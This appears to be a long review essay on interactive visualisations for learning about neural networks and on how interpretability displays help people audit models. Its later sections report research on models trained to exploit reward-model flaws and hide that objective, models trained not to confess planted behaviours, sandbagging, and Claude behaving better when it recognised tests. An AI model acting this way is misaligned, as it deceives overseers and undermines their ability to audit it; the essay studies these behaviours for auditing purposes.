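The style survived mainly where an employer pays for it. Anthropic publishes its Transformer Circuits articles, which include *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, on a website of its own. Readers can open features and graphs from within the text. These articles report new research to specialists, and Cho and colleagues note that using such material well often requires a strong background in machine learning.

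Google's PAIR group, which studies how people interact with AI, writes its Explorables for a broad audience. One of them, *Datasets Have Worldviews*, lets readers redefine a dataset's categories and see how this affects a model's classifications. Others cover fairness, diversity and language models. The Explorables deal mostly with how data and design choices affect a model's behaviour, and less with the numbers inside a network.

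### What readers do with the figures

The best record of how people use interactive articles comes from Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019), in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles on the Web*. They logged more than 50,000 visits to three articles: the guide to dimensionality reduction, *Beat Basics* and the guitar article. Readers found the articles through social media, news sites and web searches, so they were not being paid to finish them.

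Conlen reports that desktop readers spent a median of 116 seconds on the dimensionality reduction guide and that 76% of them reached the end. But 41% of those who finished never pressed a button to see another projection method, so they missed part of what the article was meant to teach. At least half of all desktop readers never used the slider.

Most readers who used the slider first pushed it all the way to the other end. One of the guide's authors had said that if people used only the two ends, a button might have been better. Only about 5% of readers went back and forth between the slider and the artworks, as someone would to find out why the picture had changed. About 15% pressed one of the buttons and then explored the resulting map.

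Readers made more use of figures that were central to the story. In *Beat Basics*, 85% of desktop readers played a rhythm. 75% of readers used the large diagrams, while 54% used the links inside sentences. In the guitar article, 23% tuned all six strings, but only 14% played an example of a more advanced tuning method and 2% adjusted it. The central figures were also larger and often appeared earlier, which may partly explain why readers used them more.

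Phone users spent about a quarter to half as long on each article as desktop users did, and 48% of phone users reached the end of the dimensionality reduction guide. Conlen recommends writing text that still makes sense to people who ignore the interactive parts.

These logs record whether someone moved a slider but not what they learned from it. A person who plays a rhythm 16 times may be comparing it carefully with another or just enjoying the sound. Only one of the three articles is about machine learning, although Distill's figures also show light use. Some Distill articles linked to notebooks where readers could rerun and change the code, and about 3% of readers opened them.

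### One experiment with two headlines

Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested whether interactivity improves learning in *Thinking Like a Scientist*. They randomly assigned people to one of four PAIR Explorables, a PDF of the same material without the interactive parts, or no tutorial. The analysis covers 605 people, about 50 in each combination of topic and format.

Before and after the tutorial, participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a company using AI to sort job applications. They identified the main problem and chose suitable remedies. The researchers first checked whether each group had improved. The Explorable groups improved significantly overall on three of the four topics, from which the researchers concluded that interactive simulations are effective.

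The groups with no tutorial improved as well, however. These are the overall scores for two of the topics, where 1 is perfect:

| Topic and group | Before | After | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews in datasets, Explorable | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| Worldviews in datasets, no tutorial | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.047 |
| Diversity, Explorable | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
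| Diversity, no tutorial | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the group had not really improved. For diversity, only the Explorable group's gain is significant, but this doesn't show that only the Explorable worked, because the two groups' gains differ by just 4 percentage points. For worldviews, they differ by 2. People can improve without a tutorial because the first test gave them practice or the second set of questions was easier.

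To find out what the Explorables added, the researchers had to compare the groups directly. They did this with a regression across all four topics:

after = β₀ + β₁ · before + β₂ · PDF + β₃ · none

The variable PDF is 1 for people who read the PDF and 0 for everyone else, and "none" is coded the same way for people without a tutorial. β₂ is therefore the average difference between PDF readers and Explorable readers who began with the same score. It was −0.01 (standard error 0.03, p = 0.642), with a 95% interval from about 7 points in favour of the Explorables to 5 points in favour of the PDFs. For people without a tutorial, the difference was −0.04, also not significant (p = 0.127).

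The first analysis shows that people improved after using interactive tutorials, and the second shows that the tutorials did not measurably beat a PDF. Anyone deciding whether to spend weeks programming figures needs the second result, which makes a large average advantage unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

An average over four topics could still hide larger effects on some of them. On the diversity questions about remedies, Explorable readers' scores rose from 0.65 to 0.86 and PDF readers' scores from 0.62 to 0.74. On identifying problems with datasets, PDF readers gained more, from 0.37 to 0.70, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for Explorable readers. With three scores for each of 12 groups, the researchers had 36 changes to examine, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. These differences are better treated as hypotheses for another experiment.

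On the language-model topic, all three groups got worse on some measures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because their outputs depend on probabilities. But people without a tutorial also got worse, so it seems at least as likely that the second test had harder questions. This was the only topic on which Explorable readers' scores did not improve, yet their rating of their own knowledge of AI rose from 3.56 to 3.77 out of 5, the largest increase for any Explorable.

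The best result for the Explorables came from questions on topics that participants had not studied. After adjusting for scores on the assigned topic, people without a tutorial scored 14 points lower than Explorable readers (p = 0.001). PDF readers scored 6 points lower, which was not significant (p = 0.19). The groups may have differed from the start, since participants were not asked these questions beforehand and it would be odd for a tutorial to help more with other topics than with its own. Even if the effect is real, it might come from reading any tutorial.

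How often people clicked or scrolled mostly had little to do with how much they improved. A few correlations were moderate, such as 0.36 between one kind of activity and improvement on fairness, but people who were already more interested may have both clicked more and learned more. The study did not test whether anyone remembered the material later.

### How much to leave to the reader

Designers can fix the order of an article or let readers choose their own path. Slides from the University of Washington's *CSE512 Narrative* call these extremes author-driven stories, which have little interaction, and reader-driven stories, which have free interaction and less of a message. A common compromise, the "martini glass", starts with a narrow guided path and then opens up for exploration.

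The reading logs are a reason to give newcomers guidance. If more than a third of the people who finish an article never press its most important buttons, the author can't rely on exploration to teach anything essential. But the logs don't show that guided readers learn more, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare a guided Explorable with an unguided one.

Cho and colleagues argue for giving readers more freedom. In most interactive articles, readers follow a set storyline and can't enter their own inputs. A slider may also offer less freedom than it appears to. Conlen's article about a climate model ends by inviting readers to explore, but it contains only 22 combinations of settings, all computed in advance. Readers can't see what the model does at other settings, so they would have trouble using it to argue against the author.

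Articles about network internals have the same limitation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, readers can examine the features behind the answer "Austin", but they can't trace Claude's features on a prompt of their own. Neuronpedia lets them do this for open models, which comes closer to what Victor wanted. Teaching tools such as Transformer Explainer and PatchLens also accept new text.

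Few readers will use this freedom, but in research a few may be enough. Distill kept its articles in public code repositories, and some readers sent in corrections or started discussions with the authors. If one person in a thousand reruns a figure and finds a mistake, everyone who reads the corrected article benefits. But a beginner who skips a slider learns nothing from other readers having used it, so an article for beginners has to make its point before anyone touches a control.

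## Live teaching tools and what learners gained from them

Some teaching tools build their explanation around a working network. When the learner changes an input or a setting, the network runs again and the picture updates. The first such tools used networks small enough to draw in full.

### Small networks in a browser

*Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a Google tool in which learners train a tiny network and watch it change. The network's input is the two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, of a point on a square. One task is to separate a cluster of points in the middle from a ring around it.

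Because there are only two inputs, the tool can show a unit's output for every point on the square, using a heatmap inside the unit's box. Suppose four units in the first layer compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). Each heatmap is blank on one half of the square and grows darker towards one edge. A unit in the next layer that adds the four outputs computes |x₁| + |x₂|. Its heatmap is pale in the centre and grows darker in every direction, so the network can use this unit to tell the cluster from the ring. Nobody can draw a GoogLeNet unit's response to every possible photograph, so any display of one is less complete.

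The tool built by Smilkov and colleagues lets learners add layers and units, change the learning rate (which sets the size of the training steps) and undo any change. Its slogan is "You can't break it. We promise." Smilkov and colleagues saw audiences laugh and gasp as a network failed to separate two interlocking spirals, and people on Reddit competed to solve that task. The tool clearly held people's interest, but their paper reports no test of what people learned.

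*GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) applied the same approach to generative adversarial networks, which consist of two networks trained in turn. The generator produces fake data, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. Learners can train one network while the other stays fixed. If they train only the generator, the fake points move towards the real ones and then overshoot, because the generator is relying on the discriminator's outdated estimate of where real points lie. Training the discriminator updates that estimate.

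GAN Lab also uses points on a plane, which avoids the distortions of a projection. Kahng and colleagues say it is an open question whether some behaviours that learners see with these points, such as all the fake points collapsing onto one spot, would be as easy to reproduce in more dimensions. They illustrate the tool's benefits with two invented users and leave measuring learning to later work. They learned from pilot users that an early version was hard to understand, even for machine learning experts, because it had no diagram of how the two networks fit together.

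CNN Explainer, a later tool by Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), runs a small image classifier with ten classes. The team interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied such networks, and concluded that beginners struggle to connect individual calculations to the overall structure. The tool therefore opens with the whole network, drawn as rows of heatmaps. Clicking a unit shows an animation of how it combines its inputs, and another click shows the numbers the network multiplies and adds at any chosen position.

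Sixteen students, most of them postgraduates, tried CNN Explainer after a short introduction. They rated it as easy to use, enjoyable and helpful, and liked the animations most. But all 16 used the tool, so their ratings can't show whether it taught them more than a lecture or a textbook would have.

### Following a token through GPT-2

Transformer Explainer also moves from overview to detail, but for a language model. It downloads GPT-2 to the learner's browser and runs it there, so learners can type their own text without installing anything. Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is well known, runs quickly and has a similar structure to newer models.

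The overview shows each token's vector as a vertical bar, with coloured bands that carry it from left to right through the model. A band's width represents the vector's length, so learners can see the MLP expand the vector. Inside an attention head, the queries are blue, the keys are red and the attention scores computed from both are purple. To stay readable, the tool shows only one block and one head at a time, and learners page through the others.

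Clicking on a component expands it into its mathematics while the surroundings fade. The attention view animates the calculation of the attention weights step by step. The output view shows how the model turns a score zᵢ for each token into a probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Learners set the temperature, T, with a slider. If three tokens have scores of 3, 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 71% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 55% at T = 2. The tokens stay in the same order when ranked by probability. A learner who has heard that temperature controls "creativity" can see that it only makes unlikely tokens more or less likely.

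Learners can also limit the choice to the k most likely tokens. With k = 2 and T = 1, the third token in this example gets a probability of 0%, and the other two get 73% and 27%.

The tool gives little space to some parts of the model, including residual connections. On instructors' advice, Cho and colleagues treated these as a supporting detail and drew them as lines that show an explanation when the learner hovers over them. That probably helps beginners, but they will still need to learn more about the residual stream before they can read logit lens displays or attribution graphs, which both depend on it.

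An earlier version of the tool had no guided tour. In a preliminary study with 145 people, 74% preferred that version to a blog post, but some didn't know where to look first. Cho and colleagues then added a text card with 20 short pages, which highlights the relevant part of the picture and suggests what to click.

### Comparing the tool with a blog post and a video

Cho and colleagues tested the finished version of Transformer Explainer on 90 people who were interested in generative AI but said they did not understand it. They randomly assigned people to use Transformer Explainer, read a popular blog post about GPT-2, or watch a video series by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut material unrelated to the quiz topics from the blog post and videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then answered seven multiple-choice questions without looking back.

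People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. They scored significantly higher than the blog group and the video group (p = 0.021 for each). The paper shows those two groups' scores only in a chart, with no averages in the text, so the p-values are a better guide to how reliable the advantage is than to how large it is.

These tests were one-sided, used to check only whether the tool did better, which halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. Doubling the reported values gives about 0.042 for the quiz, still below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The evidence for the tool's advantage in ratings of the learning experience is weaker, because those p-values would rise from 0.026 and 0.033 to about 0.052 and 0.066.

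The exclusions are a larger concern. Cho and colleagues dropped 38 of the original 128 people for failing checks on whether they had studied the material, rushing the quiz or spending too little time learning. Removing people who did nothing is reasonable, but the checks used different questions for each resource, such as one about the range of the temperature slider. If the questions about the tool were harder for inattentive people, they would have removed more of the weakest learners from the tool's group and raised its average. The paper doesn't report how many people were dropped from each group.

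Video viewers rated their understanding about as highly as tool users did, but scored about as low as blog readers on the quiz. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 and then said of the quiz, "I didn't really remember the details." Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can make people feel that they understand something they can't recall. Ratings alone would not have shown the tool's advantage over the video.

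The experiment can't show which part of the tool helped. Cho and colleagues credit interactivity, partly because users did well on output probabilities, where they could experiment with sliders, and less well on the MLP, which had no interactive features. But each topic had only one question, and the MLP question may have been harder. In open-ended comments, 26 of the 30 tool users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features. When they rated features individually, however, they rated the guided text card highest, and a similar card could accompany a fixed picture.

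The PDF comparison by Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of interactivity better because both groups had the same material, and it found no measurable advantage. Transformer Explainer's benefit may have come mostly from its guidance and consistent picture of the model, or running a live model may help more than the simpler controls in the Explorables. Either explanation would reconcile the two results, but neither experiment shows which is right.

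It is also somewhat unclear whom the tool suits. Transformer Explainer's developers describe it as a tool for non-experts, but *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) places it among tools for researchers or more knowledgeable audiences. More than half of the 90 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 30% came from computing. They rated the tool's clarity at only 3.07 out of 5, though this was the highest of its three ratings.

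### PatchLens and its workshop

Running a model in the browser limits its size. *AnimatedLLM* avoids this by playing back recordings of larger models, so learners can't run anything themselves. PatchLens sends each prompt to a remote service that hosts open models up to the size of Llama-3.1-405B. Learners can try their own text on models that researchers study, but the tool stops working if the service goes down.

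Its design grew out of the workshop with philosophy students, most of whom were unfamiliar with heatmaps. The students ran the logit lens in a programming notebook, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student prompted the model with "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. "Steward" ranked highly in some intermediate layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a general conclusion from one example.

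Several participants also wanted to change the model's state to see whether it mattered, so Lincroft and colleagues included activation patching in the tool. Another source of confusion was that the model predicts a next token at every position, not only the last. A chat window hides this, but the columns of the PatchLens grid show it.

Some of the students became less confident that they could explain how a language model works, particularly those who started out most confident. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as students seeing their own knowledge more realistically. If they are right, a drop in self-rated understanding can be a sign of progress, but the students might equally have just been confused.

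PatchLens replaces the notebook with a guided course of nine units. Each unit introduces one idea, supplies prompts that the developers have checked, and suggests that learners try one of their own. Learners can patch only one cell at a time, which is simpler than a full sweep but can't show whether other cells would have the same effect.

### Two live tools side by side

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer. On the quiz, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 out of 13 and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so it includes zero but rules out more than a very small advantage for PatchLens.

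The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. Detecting a difference of 1.2 would have taken about 200 participants. The estimate fell to 0.54 questions when the researchers put back six people they had excluded. The Transformer Explainer group started with more interest in learning about AI, which could explain part of its lead, but adjusting for this and another initial difference didn't reduce the estimate.

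Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts that weren't among the tool's examples, and Transformer Explainer users ran 27, nearly all of which extended the sentence already on the screen.

Part of this gap comes from the design of the tools. PatchLens shows nothing until the learner runs a prompt, and its course encourages learners to write their own. Transformer Explainer opens with a finished example, and nine of its users never ran anything else. In the earlier study, Transformer Explainer users rated the option to enter their own text among its three most useful features, so people may value the option without using it much.

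PatchLens users also reported lower mental demand than Transformer Explainer users, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 (p = 0.009). About a third of PatchLens users described trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. However, only 9% of PatchLens users had trouble with unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 45% of Transformer Explainer users. The complaint percentages come from short written comments, and the two researchers who classified the comments often disagreed at first. Still, the percentages fit what each tool teaches, since Transformer Explainer introduces embeddings, attention heads and sampling settings, while PatchLens avoids most technical vocabulary.

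Lower demand could therefore mean that PatchLens explained things better to people or that it gave them less to learn. The quiz results don't support the first explanation. On a standard usability questionnaire, both tools scored below the usual benchmark of 68 out of 100, with PatchLens at 59.

### What the quizzes miss

A quiz can favour one tool through its wording. One question asked what changes inside a model when a user includes three labelled examples in a prompt. The correct answer was that the model uses the examples as input and its weights don't change. Transformer Explainer teaches the word "weights", but the PatchLens course never uses it, so someone who took that course could understand the idea and still not recognise the answer. That question accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the groups.

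To make the quiz fair to both tools, Lincroft and colleagues included only topics that either tool could teach. The quiz therefore didn't test whether people could predict what patching an activation would do, which is the skill PatchLens was built around. Questions about new patches would have tested this.

The questions in the Transformer Explainer study were about the model's components, for example why attention has several heads. Three instructors, two of whom helped develop the tool, helped choose the topics. A correct answer shows that someone recognises a good description of a component, but not that they could use it to predict what GPT-2 would do with a new sentence.

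Both studies also quizzed people straight after the lesson, and neither tested what they remembered a week later or whether they used chatbots differently. PatchLens users may understand that a model generates a confident claim the same way it generates any other text, and still accept the next confident claim they read.

### When activity is not learning

PatchLens users experimented more, but the quiz provides no evidence that they learned more. One participant's comment shows that a user can be active without learning much. This person spent a lot of time dragging cells between prompts, which would appear in a session log as plenty of interaction, but said, "I don't think I got it to work."

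Even the prompts people wrote themselves need careful interpretation. Many took a pattern from the course and changed its content. One unit has the model complete a sentence about a favourite colour that the user supposedly mentioned earlier. The model has no information about the colour, because its only input is the prompt. One person rewrote the sentence to be about a favourite kind of pet. The log would look the same whether they had understood the point and wanted to check it or had copied the form without knowing what the result would show.

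Earlier research on animated algorithms found mixed results for learning. According to Wang and colleagues, studies in that field suggest that learners do better when more actively engaged. They cite a six-level engagement scale, on which answering questions about a display is the third level and changing its input is the fourth. On this scale, PatchLens users were more engaged than most Transformer Explainer users, yet they didn't score higher. The two tools taught different things, so this doesn't refute the research, but it is a reason to test learning directly rather than infer it from engagement.

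Designers could make the activity more informative by asking learners for a prediction first. Before copying the "Tower" cell into the Colosseum prompt, a learner would write down whether the model will output "Paris" or "Rome". Learners who predicted wrongly would find out that they had misunderstood something, and researchers could use the recorded predictions to see whether people improved as they went along.

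## What researchers and practitioners gain from these displays at work

People use these displays to find faults in a model, predict its mistakes or decide whether to release it. Two of the largest experiments on such tasks used simpler displays than feature dashboards or attribution graphs, but those experiments give the best measurements of how people reason from a picture of a model.

### Charts with planted faults

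In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two widely used tools, InterpretML or SHAP. InterpretML fits a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age, and draws the curves. SHAP takes a trained model and divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Both tools chart how a model uses its inputs but don't show its internal units.

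The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. For 10% of the high earners, for example, they replaced the person's age with 38, the dataset average, as if someone had carelessly filled in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants expressed doubt about the spike. Another noticed it and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Only one participant spotted duplicate job categories such as "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker".

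On average, participants caught 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a catch. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey, 197 people with machine learning experience answered questions about the same model. About half of them saw charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did react to the charts' content. But they were about as confident in the explanations as people who saw the correct charts, and about as willing to deploy the model.

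Each type of chart had an axis for a score, but at most 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score meant, and about half did not understand it at all. InterpretML users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did.

Everyone in both studies had charts, so the results can't show whether the charts helped or hurt. People with only a table of data might have caught fewer than 2.5 problems. But a chart that contained the evidence was clearly not enough for most people to notice a fault.

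### Why experts give lower ratings

In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a similar gap in ratings. Their protocol stores statistics about each network component in fixed fields, such as which concepts it responds to and which other components tend to be active at the same time. A language model then uses these fields to answer questions like "What does dimension 47 encode?"

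Fifteen people rated such answers on qualities like correctness and usefulness. For a network that generates faces, beginners gave an average of 4.17 out of 5 and experts 3.76. For an image classifier, the averages were 4.40 and 3.75. Two language models also rated the answers and gave higher ratings overall than the people did.

The raters hardly agreed with one another. A standard measure of agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was below 0.07 for both networks. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to experts' stricter standards, and point out that pairs of raters were within one point of each other 76% to 78% of the time. This is a weak defence, because two people who ignored the answers and each picked 4 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 5 a quarter of the time would be within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

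Only nine people rated each network, so a few strict individuals could account for much of the gap. It is still plausible that experts notice problems beginners miss, since the survey by Kaur and colleagues suggests the same. A designer who collects ratings mainly from beginners may therefore get ratings that are too favourable, but the experts' lower ratings don't show which answers were wrong.

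### Heatmaps on three prediction tasks

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured how well people understood an image classifier by asking them to predict its answers. The study tested six kinds of saliency map, drawn as heatmaps, with 1,150 people recruited online.

Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. The heatmaps appeared only on the images they studied, because a heatmap on a test image might give the answer away. One comparison group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without the classifier, to control for the possibility that any extra picture makes people pay more attention.

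The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. For the husky and fox tasks, the researchers chose images, half of which the classifier got wrong, so people could not do well just by naming the animal correctly.

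The table shows accuracy on the final test. Grad-CAM combines a late layer's activation maps, weighting each by its estimated effect on the answer. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

| Shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
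| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Over all three tests, both methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, but only SmoothGrad did with leaves. None of the six methods helped significantly with foxes, the task closest to an engineer's job of working out why a model fails.

The researchers also scored each method's faithfulness by removing the pixels it marked as important and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Methods with higher faithfulness scores were not more useful to people, and some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. Anyone who chooses a heatmap method by this kind of faithfulness score could therefore pick one that helps people less.

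Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps didn't help people with the fox task because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. A highlighted ear, for example, doesn't tell the reader whether its shape, size or colour mattered. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between the tasks could explain this pattern. Feature visualization and dashboards are meant to show which features matter, but this experiment did not test them. The participants were members of the public doing practical tasks, so engineers might do better or worse.

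### An error suggested by CLIP's neurons

Interpretability researchers often use a display to get an idea, then test that idea without the display. A well-known example is *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), in which Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They examined its neurons using synthesised images and the dataset images that activated them most. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to images of the word "spider". Another responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs.

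If a neuron in CLIP responds to both an object and writing associated with it, the writing alone might make CLIP misidentify a picture. When researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. It also classified a photograph of a poodle with dollar signs drawn over it as a piggy bank.

These mistakes are good evidence that the neurons' mixed responses matter to CLIP's behaviour, because anyone can check them without trusting the synthesised images. They are weaker evidence that researchers needed the images to think of the test. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, so someone who knew only how CLIP was trained might have thought of it too.

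### Teams looking for a hidden objective

An auditing exercise allows a better comparison because several teams look for the same fault. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Some of its training data were invented documents describing these flaws. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

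Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to expose it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

The exercise shows that more access can help, but not how much the features contributed, because the successful teams had both the features and the data. The documents described the flaws in plain words, so a team that found those documents was already close to the answer. Later in the study, the researchers examined eight techniques separately, but by then they knew what they were looking for.

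In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar exercise with AI agents as the investigators. The agents examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Some agents could read descriptions of its activations written by natural language autoencoders. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), these agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times the rate of the comparison methods.

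Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed even without the model's training data. This is stronger evidence for the value of internals than the contest between human teams, because the agents could not have found the answer by searching documents. But the agents failed at least 85% of the time, and their results may not apply to people reading the same text.

### Comparing internals with better prompts

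In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many more tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned from chats that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it. All of them were also trained not to confess.

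The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tools had another language model write many varied prompts and collect the replies. One gave the model being studied raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another forced the first words of each reply and raised it to 51.6%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

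Sparse autoencoder features and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, did better. The five tools that used internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by more than three points on models given the stronger training.

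In one case, the features didn't help more because the agent failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. The hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The feature labels correctly referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. A person who knows how programmers cheat on tests might have worked out the behaviour from the labels.

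The results also depend on how well the models conceal their planted behaviors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes another set of models with planted biases and an AI agent that tried to identify them. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more often the agent succeeded by prompting alone (rank correlation 0.79). Tests on models that often mention their biases would therefore overstate how well prompting works on a model that conceals a fault well.

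Prompting did not reliably overcome concealment in AuditBench either. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which prompting was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Would the discovery have happened anyway?

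A discovery made with a display doesn't prove that the display was needed, as one AuditBench case shows. Some of the models expressed doubts about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy.

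The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two prompting tools, 14 with activation oracles, eight with features and one with chat. A paper that compared features only with chat would make a persuasive case for features, but would leave out the tools that worked better.

Most published reports of discoveries made with these displays don't test whether people could have made the same discoveries without them. The researchers describe what they saw in a display and how they confirmed it, which can establish that the finding is true. To find out whether the display was necessary, they would need equally skilled investigators to spend as much time looking for the same thing without it. They would also have to report the searches that found nothing, because a method that works once in 50 tries can still produce several impressive examples.

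*How to train your model organism* recommends testing tools that use a model's internals in combination with prompting, since anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly prompt it too. In its experiments, using such a tool takes up two of the agent's turns. This makes the comparison more realistic, because a person who spends an hour reading features can't spend that hour asking the model questions.

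Investigators may need only a prompt that triggers a bad behaviour to find it, but prompts alone are not enough to learn how the model produces an answer, as in the Dallas example.

### Internals in checks before release

AI companies have begun to examine models' internals before releasing them. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic looked for features that had become stronger during training. Some responded to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that Claude might recognise when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed related representations, Claude behaved badly more often in some tests. Its good behaviour in those tests had therefore depended partly on treating them as tests, which Anthropic could not have learned by counting good replies.

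Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a news report, describes a similar use in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The written descriptions of activations indicated that Claude sometimes took a situation for a test without saying so. Dubach reports this in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Anthropic found it in less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share their data.

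The difference is large, but each description comes from a language model that may be inferring from the topic that the text looks like a test. Dubach also notes that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because of their early training examples, for which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined a model's thoughts. That style isn't evidence that Claude thinks in such sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and those checks matter more than how convincing the descriptions sound.

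Companies choose which investigations to publish, so system cards are a poor guide to how often this work finds something useful. They do show that practitioners use internals to check whether a model detects that it is being tested. This is hard to settle by prompting, because a model that detects a test may also detect when a question is about the test.

### When a simpler classifier does better

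The best-known case against sparse autoencoders comes from a team that had invested heavily in them. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that were missing from the training examples. The simple alternative was a linear probe, which reads the activation vector h directly:

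p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and training on labelled prompts sets w and b. The sparse autoencoder version used the values of one or a few features instead of h.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on new kinds of prompts. A single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples well. Several features combined could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

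This result, like the tests of feature sensitivity, gives readers of dashboards a reason not to use a feature as a detector. An engineer with labelled examples can train a better detector with less work. Supporters reply that detecting a known concept is the wrong test. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that features are most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An engineer can't train a probe for a fault that nobody has thought of, but might come across it in a list of features.

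That reply fits DeepMind's results, since the team had to decide to look for harmful intent before it could label any prompts. AuditBench is a closer test of the reply because its agent didn't know which behaviour to look for, and the features still added little. But the agent was a fairly small model reading filtered lists of features, and an experienced researcher with a full dashboard could follow up an odd feature in ways the agent did not.
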